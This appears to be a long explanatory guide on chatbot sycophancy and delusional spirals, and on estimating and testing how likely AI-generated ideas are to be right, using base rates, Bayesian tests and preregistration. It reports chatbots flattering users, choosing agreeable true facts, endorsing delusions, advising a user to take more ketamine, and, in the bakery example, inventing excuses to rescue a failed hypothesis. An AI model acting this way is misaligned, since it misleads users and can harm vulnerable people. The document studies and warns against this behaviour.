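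A bot that can't invent facts causes fewer spirals, but it can still choose which of the two true facts to report. When the user states the false claim, at least one fact supports it 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), while an impartial bot would report such a fact only 40% of the time. A user who states the true claim can get support more often, 84% of the time. In a calculation with the same settings, a bot that always chose the more agreeable fact would eventually lead about 15% of users to 99% confidence in the false claim.

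Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how often it is. She spirals much less. If the bot is sycophantic in most rounds, she notices that its reports follow her opinions and stops learning from them. If it is sycophantic in half of the rounds or fewer, its reports are still informative on average, so she keeps learning from them, and an unlucky run can mislead her. A bot that reports only true facts is more dangerous to this user than one that makes facts up, probably because it is harder to detect that the bot is choosing facts to suit her.

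The model is simplified. Its user gets information only from the bot, never asks a friend, and starts out giving an outlandish claim a 50% chance of being true. Spirals are rarer when the user starts out more sceptical, but the pattern is the same. Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how robust real people could be. That seems too strong, because a stubborn person who ignored the bot would never spiral, though they would never learn anything from it either. The simulations are best read as proof that careful reasoning about a biased selection of evidence isn't enough protection, but they don't measure how many real users are at risk.

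### Real cases

During long conversations with a chatbot, Allan Brooks came to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Chandra and colleagues cite Hill and Freedman's 2025 reporting on the case in *The New York Times*. Transcripts show that Brooks eventually suspected the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral, much like some of the informed users in the simulations. Language models now prove theorems, so a mathematical discovery made with one is not absurd in itself, and the subject of his belief would not have been a reliable warning.

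Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, first used a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a non-profit organisation for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 broadly similar cases.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who had suffered such harm. They used a language model to label the messages, and its labels agreed moderately well with their own on a sample. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. One participant's conversations covered psychedelic drugs, misdiagnoses and new discoveries in mathematics and physics, and the participant then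 tried to found a church.

Everyone in the study had been harmed, so it can't show whether 80% is unusual or whether the sycophancy caused the delusions. Some people may already have held strong beliefs that the chatbot then agreed with. The logs do show that user and chatbot reinforce each other in some real conversations, as they did in the simulations.

### How sycophantic current models are

How much a model agrees with a user depends a lot on the question. *Narration-of-Thought (2026)* found that four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost never echoed a user's opinion, backed down when challenged or accepted a false premise. But when given the same conflict from each side in turn, models told both people that they were not in the wrong in at least 60% of a very small sample.

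A larger study in *Science* found similar behaviour in 11 models, including GPT-5. The models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that they also sided with 51% of people whom members of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. Making the wording more neutral did not change the effect on users, so a neutral tone does not show that a chatbot is impartial.

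Anthropic found less sycophancy in its own data. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), it reports that Claude behaved sycophantically in 9% of the conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality.

The best evidence on conversations that have already gone wrong comes from *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), which replayed excerpts from the chats of 18 harmed users to newer models and had another model judge the replies. GPT-4o, the model behind most of the original chats, showed behaviours such as endorsing a delusion in 50.3% of the relevant replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Rates of sycophancy ranged from 9.9% for a small Qwen model to 37.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of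 delusion-related behaviour by about four percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared with one another. Together, they suggest that recent models hold firm on simple facts much more often than on matters where no answer can be looked up. New ideas usually fall in the second group.

How a user phrases a question also affects the accuracy of the answer. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tested models on questions that included a wrong belief, such as asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London". The added belief raised error rates in all the models. Models given extra training to sound warm had error rates 11 percentage points higher than the originals on these questions.

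### Warning signs and what to do about them

An exciting idea may still be right, so it would be a mistake to drop it just because a chatbot praised it. The signs below show that the conversation no longer provides evidence about the idea. They are inferred from the research and have not been validated as a test.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Every example so far fits the idea | Collect examples by a method that ignores the idea, such as taking the last 20 records |
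| Confidence has risen, but no fact has come from outside the chat | Go back to the confidence you had before the conversation |
| The chatbot calls the idea groundbreaking or historic | Delete the praise and list the factual claims that remain |
| The chatbot also agrees with the opposite idea when someone proposes it in a new conversation | Give its agreement no weight in either direction |
| The idea now explains far more than it did at first | Write down the original claim and judge only that |
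| You suspect flattery and ask the same chatbot whether it is flattering you | Take the question to a person or source outside the conversation |

For the physiotherapist, the first response would mean pulling the files of the last 20 patients who healed slowly, whether or not those files mention sleep, and of 20 who healed at the usual speed. If bad sleepers are equally common in both groups, that is evidence against the idea, however well the chatbot's examples fitted it.

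The second response is easier for someone who wrote down a confidence level at the start. A person who was 30% confident on Monday and is 90% confident on Thursday can go through the conversation and mark every fact they have confirmed elsewhere. If there are none, the extra 60 points came from agreement, repetition and good prose. A new argument can justify a change of mind without new facts, but only if its steps hold up when someone checks them.

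A user can compare an AI's replies to opposite ideas in a few minutes, using two new conversations. The physiotherapist could propose in one that bad sleepers heal more slowly, and in the other that they heal at the same speed. The user can also ask the AI to criticise the idea in a new conversation. Both checks work better if the user doesn't reveal which answer they hope for.

Some warning signs concern the person more than the idea. Someone who is sleeping little, hiding the conversations, withdrawing from family or changing their medication on a chatbot's advice should stop the conversation and talk to a doctor and someone they trust before trying to work out whether the idea is true. If they are thinking of harming themselves or anyone else, they need emergency help straight away.

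## How likely a new machine-generated idea is to be right

A physiotherapist who no longer counts a chatbot's praise as evidence still needs to estimate, before testing the sleep idea, how likely it is to be true. Statisticians call this estimate a prior. A log of checked answers can't provide one for a new idea, so the best starting point is a base rate, the share of similar ideas that turned out to be true.

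### Finding ideas to compare with

A useful comparison group for a new AI idea contains ideas of the same kind from a model of similar ability, including the ones that failed. Most news about AI discoveries leaves out the failures. Ten successful ideas amount to a success rate of 50% if there were 20 attempts, or 1% if there were 1,000.

It also helps to split the idea into separate claims. An exciting idea usually has to be true, answer the person's actual question, and be new. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) shows how many answers can fail at each stage. In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent, on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. The agent checked its own answers and kept 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians graded 200 of these and found the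 other 12 too ambiguous to grade.

| | Answers | Share of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by the agent and gradable | 200 | |
| Technically correct | 63 | 32% |
| Answered the question Erdős meant | 13 | 21% |
| Apparently new | 5 | 38% |

Only 2.5% of the graded answers passed every stage. Fifty correctly solved a misread version of the problem, which was often trivial. A chatbot can likewise give a sound solution to an easier business problem than the one it was asked to solve.

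The right base rate is 5 in 200 for someone who sees only answers that the agent has already approved, and 5 in 700 for someone choosing a problem to give it. Neither figure measures how well the agent proves theorems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the ratio of 13 to 700 doesn't measure this either, because the 13 include solutions that the agent found in published papers, and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

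### True but not new

Eight of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature. The agent found five of them there and worked out the other three itself. One of those three problems was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test, and a 1981 paper had answered another in passing.

Feng and colleagues at one point counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to five as they searched further for earlier work. This search took longer than checking the proofs. They also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training text without crediting it.

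In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) gave 13 experts 50 AI-generated research documents and asked them to look for similar existing work, instead of just rating how original each document seemed. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased earlier work or borrowed heavily from it. The documents came from older systems, so the percentage may be different now, but the method is still good because someone trying to find the original will probably search harder than someone rating novelty.

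A duplicate idea can be good news for someone who only wants it to work. If someone has already tested the sleep idea on 300 patients, the physiotherapist can read the result instead of starting from a guess. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes how the model found published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the database had not marked as solved, which saved mathematicians from solving them again. Duplication does matter to someone who wants to publish, patent or take credit for the idea.

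An empty search is harder to interpret. Perhaps nobody has thought of the idea, or perhaps several people tried it, found nothing and never published. If an idea is obvious and easy to test, the lack of reports should lower its prior a little.

### What happened when researchers carried out AI ideas

An idea can look much better on paper than it does after someone has tried it, so experts' ratings of untested ideas may be a poor basis for a prior. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) measured this difference in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. In an earlier study, reviewers had scored research ideas from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, higher than ideas from human experts. For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas (24 from the AI and 19 from people). Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, without revealing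 their source.

The researchers spent 103 hours on average running the experiments and writing a short paper. A panel of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of each idea, then rated the finished projects from 1 to 10.

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
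| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas' scores hardly changed on three of them, though their overall score also dropped.

The study firmly shows that the AI ideas lost the advantage they had on paper, but not that the human ideas were better. The human ideas scored higher on every measure after execution, but none of those differences was significant when each project counted once. Counting all 181 reviews separately gives the human ideas a significant lead on everything except novelty. That method treats four or five reviews of the same project as independent, so the comparison by project is safer.

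One reason is that the first reviewers had no results and often assumed that a method would work. Later reviewers could see, for example, that an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The AI also proposed studies that were too expensive. In six of its projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

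The early scores also poorly predicted which individual ideas would do well. Most correlations between scores before and after execution were weak, and the correlation for excitement about AI ideas was moderately negative. This is a good reason not to raise a prior much when an idea reads well, even to an expert.

All the ideas were about ways of prompting language models, so the drop could be larger or smaller in other fields. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also far behind current models, and only repeating the study with a newer one could show how much of the gap remains. The scores can't be turned into a base rate either, because a score of 4 out of 10 for effectiveness doesn't mean 40% of the ideas worked.

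### What scientists think of AI hypotheses about their own work

Scientists who have just written a paper are among the people best placed to judge a new hypothesis on its subject. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 language models the background and central puzzle of 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, but not the papers' own hypotheses, and asked for new ones. They invited the scientists who wrote the papers to rate five AI hypotheses each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt the idea. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

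Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field. Social scientists rated the AI hypotheses less novel, less feasible and less probable than other scientists did. Bao and colleagues suggest that models do worse where researchers disagree about how to interpret findings, because there is no consensus to imitate. Readers should perhaps start with less confidence in an AI idea about school discipline than in one about an enzyme.

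These are opinions about untested hypotheses, so they can't be used to estimate how often machine-generated hypotheses are right. Scientists thought a hypothesis more probable when it resembled their own, which could mean that such hypotheses really were more likely to be right or that people favour their own ideas. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, even though they did not rate the ideas' quality lower.

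The study also found that models that don't reason before answering tended to produce similar hypotheses for the same paper, so agreement among three such models is weaker evidence than it seems. Every model was less likely than the scientists to propose that something has no effect. The chatbot probably won't suggest that sleep makes no difference, so the physiotherapist may have to add that hypothesis to the list.

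### Counting the failures

Mathematics has some of the best data on whether AI ideas are right, because mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Even so, a success rate is hard to calculate from announcements. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of AI results on open problems, presents its list as a record of claims, because some may turn out to contain errors or repeat earlier work.

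In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, equal to about 9% of the number of problems attempted. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. It could also be lower, because many results had no formal proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that 127 problems had machine-checkable code and that OpenAI had not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve.

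OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that an agent built to check proofs found mistakes in 11 of the manuscripts. By late November, about 42% of the main results had formal proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in the same article, expected most of the results to be right or fixable.

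A correct new result may still not matter much to a particular reader. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided the problem of missing failures by choosing the questions in advance. It gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt, and accepted only proofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, solved two, and the other four solved none. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, as in the audit log, Astra's success rate is plausibly between roughly 1% and 10%.

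Bloom had picked the conjectures because they were difficult and interesting, so Astra would presumably do much better on ordinary problems. Further attempts, some with bigger budgets, raised its total to five of the 68. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000. A success rate therefore also depends on how many attempts are made and how much money is spent on them.

Success rates for laboratory hypotheses are harder to find. Machines have tested their own hypotheses for years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a robot that formed competing hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to tell them apart, and revised the probability of each. But Si and colleagues note that earlier studies testing ideas from language models had carried out only one or two of them, far too few to estimate a rate.

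None of these figures applies directly to a new product or a treatment for slow healing, but they show what to ask about any claimed success rate: how hard the problems were, who chose them, how many attempts failed, and what counted as a success.

### What a good test result is worth

Suppose 5 of 100 ideas are true. A test passes 80% of the true ideas and 10% of the false ones. The ideas that pass then go through a second test with the same pass rates.

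| | True ideas | False ideas | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Passed one test | 4 | 9.5 | 30% |
| Passed two independent tests | 3.2 | 0.95 | 77% |

On average 13.5 ideas pass the first test, and 70% of them are false. The test is decent, but there are 19 false ideas for every true one, so the 10% of false ideas that pass still outnumber the true ones.

Each pass multiplies the odds that an idea is true by 8, because true ideas pass 80% of the time and false ones 10%. For an idea with a 5% prior, the odds rise from 0.053 (1 to 19) to 0.42 after one pass and 3.4 after two. Two passes would raise a 1% prior to only 39%, and a 20% prior to 94%.

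The second test adds this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Suppose both tests are reviews by the same chatbot. If half of the false ideas that passed the first review also pass the second, instead of one in ten, only 40% of the ideas that pass both are true. If all of them pass again, the second review adds nothing.

Testing also rejects some true ideas. The first test rejects one of the five, and the two tests together reject 1.8 on average. Still, only about 1% of the ideas that fail the first test are true, so a failure is fairly strong evidence against an idea with a low prior.

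### Picking the best of 20 ideas

When people ask a chatbot for 20 ideas, they usually test the one that looks best, and they have probably overrated it. Every judgement contains some error, and an idea is more likely to be ranked first if the error is in its favour. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

Suppose the real quality of the ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the user's judgement adds an error with the same standard deviation.

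1. The ratings vary more than the real quality does, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41.
2. The highest of 20 values from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking idea gets a rating of about 5 + 1.87 × 1.41 = 7.6.
3. Real quality and error contribute equally to the variation in the ratings, so on average half of that idea's 2.6-point advantage is real. Its expected quality is 6.3.

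Choosing the top-rated idea still works, since its expected quality of 6.3 is well above the average of 5, but it would be a mistake to plan as if the idea were a 7.6. Asking for 100 ideas raises the winner's expected quality to 6.8 and its rating to 8.5, so the gap between the two grows from 1.3 points to 1.7.

The share of the best-looking idea's advantage that is real equals the variance of real quality divided by the variance of the ratings (variance is the standard deviation squared). The assumption that error is as large as the real spread may understate the error. Bao and colleagues looked at reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that when one reviewer preferred one submission to another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. If error equalled the real spread, they would agree about 67% of the time. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, 61% agreement means that only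 about a third of the advantage is real.

That estimate is rough, and it counts whatever reviewers agree on as quality, which may include good prose. The reviewers also had finished papers to read, and an idea nobody has tried is probably harder to judge.

Letting a chatbot choose may not help. In Bao and colleagues' study, the ratings of three AI judges never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. At that level, scientists would on average rate an AI's top pick out of 20 ideas only 0.65 standard deviations above the mean (0.35 × 1.87). The judges were older models, and AI can do better with the right training. When the researchers trained a small model on the scientists' ratings, it correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two biology hypotheses a scientist would find more novel.

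A simple remedy is to have someone who took no part in the choice rate the chosen idea without seeing the first rating. Any error in this second rating had no effect on which idea was chosen, so it is as likely to make the rating too low as too high.

Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random rather than picking the highest-scoring ones, so the optimizer's curse does not explain why the AI ideas' scores fell. Someone who picks a favourite from a chatbot's list may face both the optimizer's curse and whatever lowered those scores.

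### When the prior is too low

Giving every new AI idea a prior near zero can do as much harm as believing them all. Suppose someone assumes that 1% of a model's ideas are true when the real figure is 20%. After an idea passes the test above, they put its probability at 7% or 8% and drop it, when it should be 67%. With a prior that low, they might not run the test at all, and would then lose every true idea on the list.

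Success rates in mathematics rose very quickly in 2026. In January, Feng and colleagues judged that none of their agent's five new solutions was worth a research paper on its own. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a famous Erdős conjecture about distances between points, a result that many mathematicians consider worthy of a top journal, according to Liu. The October manuscripts covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems by one ranking, mostly from a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). In November, a mathematician working with Claude released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A prior based on January's results would have been far too low by autumn, so it helps to note which model a base rate comes from and to give older results less weight.

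It is unclear how far this progress carries over to other subjects. A mathematics agent can try a problem many times and discard every proof that fails a formal check. A chatbot suggesting why customers leave a gym has no such check, and a better model may just produce a more convincing wrong explanation. But newer models also know more and reason better, so their ideas about gyms have probably improved at least a little.

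Strong evidence can overcome a low prior. If a check passes 80% of true claims and only one in 10,000 false claims, passing it once raises the probability that a claim is true from 1% to about 99%. A formal proof is roughly that kind of check, provided the formal statement expresses the question. Few everyday ideas can get evidence that strong, so for most of them the prior still matters after the first test.

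For the sleep idea, the physiotherapist might choose a range of 5% to 20%. Poor sleep could plausibly slow healing, which argues against a figure near zero, but nothing outside the chat supports the idea yet. The range is a judgement, because nobody has a base rate for exactly this kind of idea. Passing the test described above would raise the probability to between 30% and 67%, and failing it would lower the probability to about 5% or less. At either end of the range, a pass would justify another test and a failure would justify dropping the idea.

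## Turning the idea into a hypothesis with a test fixed in advance

An idea with a 5% to 20% chance of being right, like the physiotherapist's sleep idea, is too unlikely to believe but may be worth testing. The physiotherapist needs a way to take it seriously for a few weeks without starting to rely on it.

### Entertaining, pursuing, believing and acting

Entertaining an idea means thinking through what would follow if it were true, which takes little effort and commits nobody to anything, while pursuing it means spending time or money to find out whether it is true. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) that the standards for pursuing a theory are separate from those for accepting it. Scientists often work on a theory they consider less well supported than its rival, and Laudan thought this was rational if the theory had recently been solving problems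 faster. If everyone worked only on the best-supported theory, a new one would never get the attention it needs to catch up.

Laudan's standard requires a track record, which a chatbot's new idea doesn't have. Whether to pursue such an idea depends more on how likely it is to be true, how valuable it would be if true, and how much time and money a test would take.

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to think or do. People can choose what they accept but not what they believe. A defence lawyer may believe that a client is guilty and still accept the client's innocence as a premise in court.

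Cohen's distinction helps people who are excited by an idea, because they can't stop it from feeling true. But they can hold it as a hypothesis, which means pursuing it without yet accepting it. The physiotherapist can feel almost sure about sleep and still plan the same treatment for good and bad sleepers until the results are in.

People can easily accept an idea without noticing. Someone who types "Since poor sleep slows healing, design a programme for my patients" has already assumed the idea is true, and the chatbot will probably build on it. Asking "If poor sleep slowed healing, what would the patients' records show?" lets them consider the idea without accepting it.

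Acting as if something were true doesn't require believing it. People sensibly carry an umbrella even when they think it probably won't rain.

### Writing the hypothesis record

Suppose a bakery owner notices that purchases have fallen 12% since early March. He asks a chatbot why, and mentions that the council moved the bus stop away from his shop that week. The chatbot replies that commuters no longer pass his door on their way to work. This sounds right to him, and he starts pricing a stall beside the new stop.

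He has not yet looked at how purchases vary by hour. Before he does, he fills in a record.

| Entry | What the owner writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Commuters stopped buying breakfast here because the council moved the bus stop. Most of the lost purchases were therefore on weekdays before 9:30. |
| Strongest rival | I raised prices by 8% the same week, and customers now buy less at all hours. |
| What the claim forbids | A fall spread evenly over the day and the week |
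| Observation | The share of lost purchases that fell on weekdays before 9:30, comparing the eight weeks before the move with the eight weeks after |
| Prior | 30% |
| Expected result | 80% or more if the claim is right, about 30% if the rival is right |
| Rejection condition | Less than 50% |
| Faults that would void the test | A wrong till clock, or days when the shop was shut |
| Deadline | Friday evening |

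The claim is two sentences long. The first states the cause, and the second states the effect it should have had on sales. A claim that needs more than two sentences is usually several claims, and the owner should pick one to test.

The rival explanation should be the one he would least like to argue against. He never told the chatbot about the price rise, so it could not have suggested that as a rival. Even researchers seldom name one. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, examined 381 papers with hypotheses in psychology, health and related fields, and found competing hypotheses in only about 8%.

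Listing what the claim rules out shows whether it is testable. "Sales depend on how many people notice the shop" fits any sales figures, so it cannot be tested. The owner then looks for the observation on which the predictions of the claim and its rival differ most. According to King, the robot scientist Adam chose its yeast experiments the same way. Weekday mornings used to bring in 30% of purchases, so if a price rise put off everyone equally, about 30% of the lost purchases would be from those hours. If the bus stop is the cause, nearly all of the lost purchases should come from those hours.

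The rejection condition needs a number, because "drop the idea if mornings don't look too bad" would let the owner decide what counts as bad after seeing the figures. The deadline matters because without one, people can base decisions on the idea for months without testing it.

Data the till collected weeks ago can still test the claim, as long as neither the owner nor the chatbot has seen the hourly figures. If either has, the claim may have been shaped to fit them.

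### What makes a test severe

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper argued that a theory has more content the more outcomes it rules out, and that passing a test counts in its favour only if it could easily have failed. Deborah Mayo developed this into an account of severe testing, set out in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). A claim passes a severe test if the result fits the claim and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit if the claim were false.

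The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result supports a claim over its rival. It is the chance of the result if the claim is true, divided by the chance of the same result if the rival is true. The owner can estimate it for anything he might take as evidence.

| Observation | Chance if the bus stop is to blame | Chance if the price rise is to blame | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases fell in March | 100% | 100% | 1 |
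| A regular grumbles about the new bus stop | 70% | 50% | 1.4 |
| At least half of the lost purchases were on weekday mornings | 90% | 10% | 9 |

Both explanations predict the fall in purchases, so it doesn't help us choose between them, even though it made the chatbot's theory feel convincing. In the number-rule experiment, number sets that fitted people's guesses misled them in the same way. The hourly figures are much more useful. If the bus-stop idea has a prior probability of 30%, passing the test would raise that to about 79% and failing would lower it to about 5%.

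These chances are guesses, and the owner should adjust them if he sees how either explanation could produce the pattern the other predicts. For example, commuters may care more about prices than pensioners do, which is one reason he gives the rival explanation a 10% chance of passing the test instead of 1%.

Some tests are much better at rejecting ideas than at supporting them. If 99% of true ideas pass a test and so do 50% of false ones, a pass only roughly doubles the odds that an idea is true, but a failure divides them by 50. Such a test makes a good first screen if it takes little time or money.

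A likelihood ratio compares only the explanations someone has thought of. If a café across the road had started selling breakfast in March, the bakery would also have lost purchases mainly in the mornings. A pass would then favour the bus stop over the price rise, but not over the café. Mayo also objects that a likelihood ratio on its own ignores how someone arrived at the hypothesis. Anyone who has already seen the data can make up an explanation that fits them perfectly.

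### The result, and the temptation to rescue the idea

On Friday the owner opens the hourly figures. Purchases fell from 8,000 in the eight weeks before the move to 7,040 in the eight weeks after. On weekdays before 9:30 they fell from 2,400 to 2,090. Weekday mornings therefore account for 310 of the 960 lost purchases, or 32%. That is below 50%, so he should drop the idea.

He pastes the figures into the chat instead. The chatbot replies that commuters who bought breakfast probably came back for lunch, so losing them would reduce sales all day. The explanation is reasonable, and he feels relieved. But if he accepts it and goes on pricing the stall, the test could not have changed his mind, because he would also have counted a loss concentrated in the mornings as support.

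Popper accepted such repairs only if the added assumption made the theory easier to refute. The lunch version can meet this standard if the owner treats it as a new hypothesis with its own record. Commuters are not at work at weekends, so the new version rules out a large fall on Saturdays and Sundays, and he hasn't looked at those figures yet. Customers made 2,000 weekend purchases before the move. The lunch version predicts about 2,000 afterwards, and the price rise predicts about 1,760. He writes down that he will drop the idea if the figure is below 1,880, then checks and finds 1,770.

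The chatbot could now suggest that commuters used to recommend the bakery to friends who shop at weekends. Each added assumption like this makes the idea more complicated and less likely to be true, so the owner can stop pursuing it at this point.

Some excuses for a failed test are valid. If the till had missed the change to summer time in late March, it would have recorded 10:00 purchases as 9:00, hiding a loss of morning trade. The owner listed a wrong clock as a possible fault in advance, so he compares the till with the card reader and finds that they agree. He should still check a fault that occurs to him only after a disappointing result, but he should ask whether he would have looked for it if the result had pleased him. He should also check passes as strictly as failures.

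The test doesn't prove that the bus stop had no effect, since the owner estimates that one true idea in ten would fail it. It also doesn't show that the price rise is to blame, because a general drop in spending would also reduce purchases at all hours. The price rise needs a test too. The owner didn't change the price of coffee, so he could check whether customers who buy only coffee have become just as scarce.

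### Evidence that fixing the test in advance matters

Suppose the owner had skipped the record and looked through ten breakdowns of his sales, by hour, weekday, product and so on, ready to take any striking pattern as support for the bus-stop idea. If each breakdown has a 5% chance of showing a striking pattern by luck, the chance that at least one does is 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the idea is true and the relevant breakdown would reveal it 80% of the time, that chance rises to 87%. A pattern somewhere among the ten therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 2.2 (87% / 40%), compared with 16 (80% / 5%) for a pattern in the one breakdown he had chosen beforehand.

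Researchers face the same temptation with far more data. Many now preregister their studies, publicly filing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their main outcome in advance.

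Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported success in nearly half of these trials, close to the rate before 2000.

The comparison has serious confounds because other things changed along with registration. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became directly involved in running most of the trials. The outcomes differed too. Ten of the 17 earlier successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the state of the arteries, which are easier to change than the number of heart attacks or deaths. But the difference in outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because among trials whose main outcome was deaths or events such as heart attacks and strokes, about half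 of the earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop.

For a registered report, a journal reviews a study's plan and commits to publishing the paper, whatever the results, before anyone collects data. Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers in the field. The main result was negative in 56% of the registered reports and 4% of the ordinary papers, according to *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*.

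O'Mahony points out that Scheel and colleagues did not match the papers in their comparison by journal or topic, and that they counted only the first hypothesis in each, which researchers may choose in an ordinary paper because the data supported it. O'Mahony therefore matched each registered report with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, on topics as similar as possible, and counted every hypothesis. On average, the data at least partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper.

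Even this smaller gap has other possible causes. Researchers may save their riskiest hypotheses for a format that guarantees publication, and the people who classified the papers knew which type they were reading. Some of the gap also exists because many ordinary studies with negative results are never published. That part of the benefit doesn't apply to the bakery owner, who will see his result either way. He gains only from being unable to change what counts as success after seeing it.

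Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic powers, suggests how much researchers can shift their results. If such powers don't exist, about 5% of tests should come out significant by chance. *Registered reports* compares 25 registered reports, whose plans a journal had reviewed in advance, with 35 ordinary papers. In the ordinary papers, 28.4% of the tests were significant, against 8.4% in the registered reports. The registered reports contained only 131 tests, so 8.4% is compatible with chance alone.

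A vague plan seems to help little. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test results from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Registration alone made no detectable difference, and many registrations contained too little detail to restrict what researchers did later. Studies that also had a detailed analysis plan showed less p-hacking. The economists who wrote such plans may already have been more careful, but the result is a good reason to write "less than 50% of the lost purchases" in the record and not just "check the mornings".

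Fixing a test in advance still leaves room to look for surprises. *Practical routes to preregistration* explains that researchers can add unplanned analyses to a registered report afterwards. The bakery owner can likewise browse his sales freely, provided he treats any pattern he finds as a new idea and tests it on next month's figures.

### A procedure for supposed breakthroughs

*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a September 2025 post by eggsyntax on the forum LessWrong, sets out three steps for people who think they have made a scientific discovery with a chatbot.

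1. Give a short document about the idea to a leading model that has never discussed it, preferably from a new account with no memory of earlier chats. Ask for a critical analysis without revealing whose idea it is, and decide how much weight the answer will get before reading it.
2. State a specific, measurable hypothesis, design an experiment that would expose it if it were false, preregister the prediction and the analysis, and run the experiment. If that would cost too much, shrink the hypothesis until a test is affordable.
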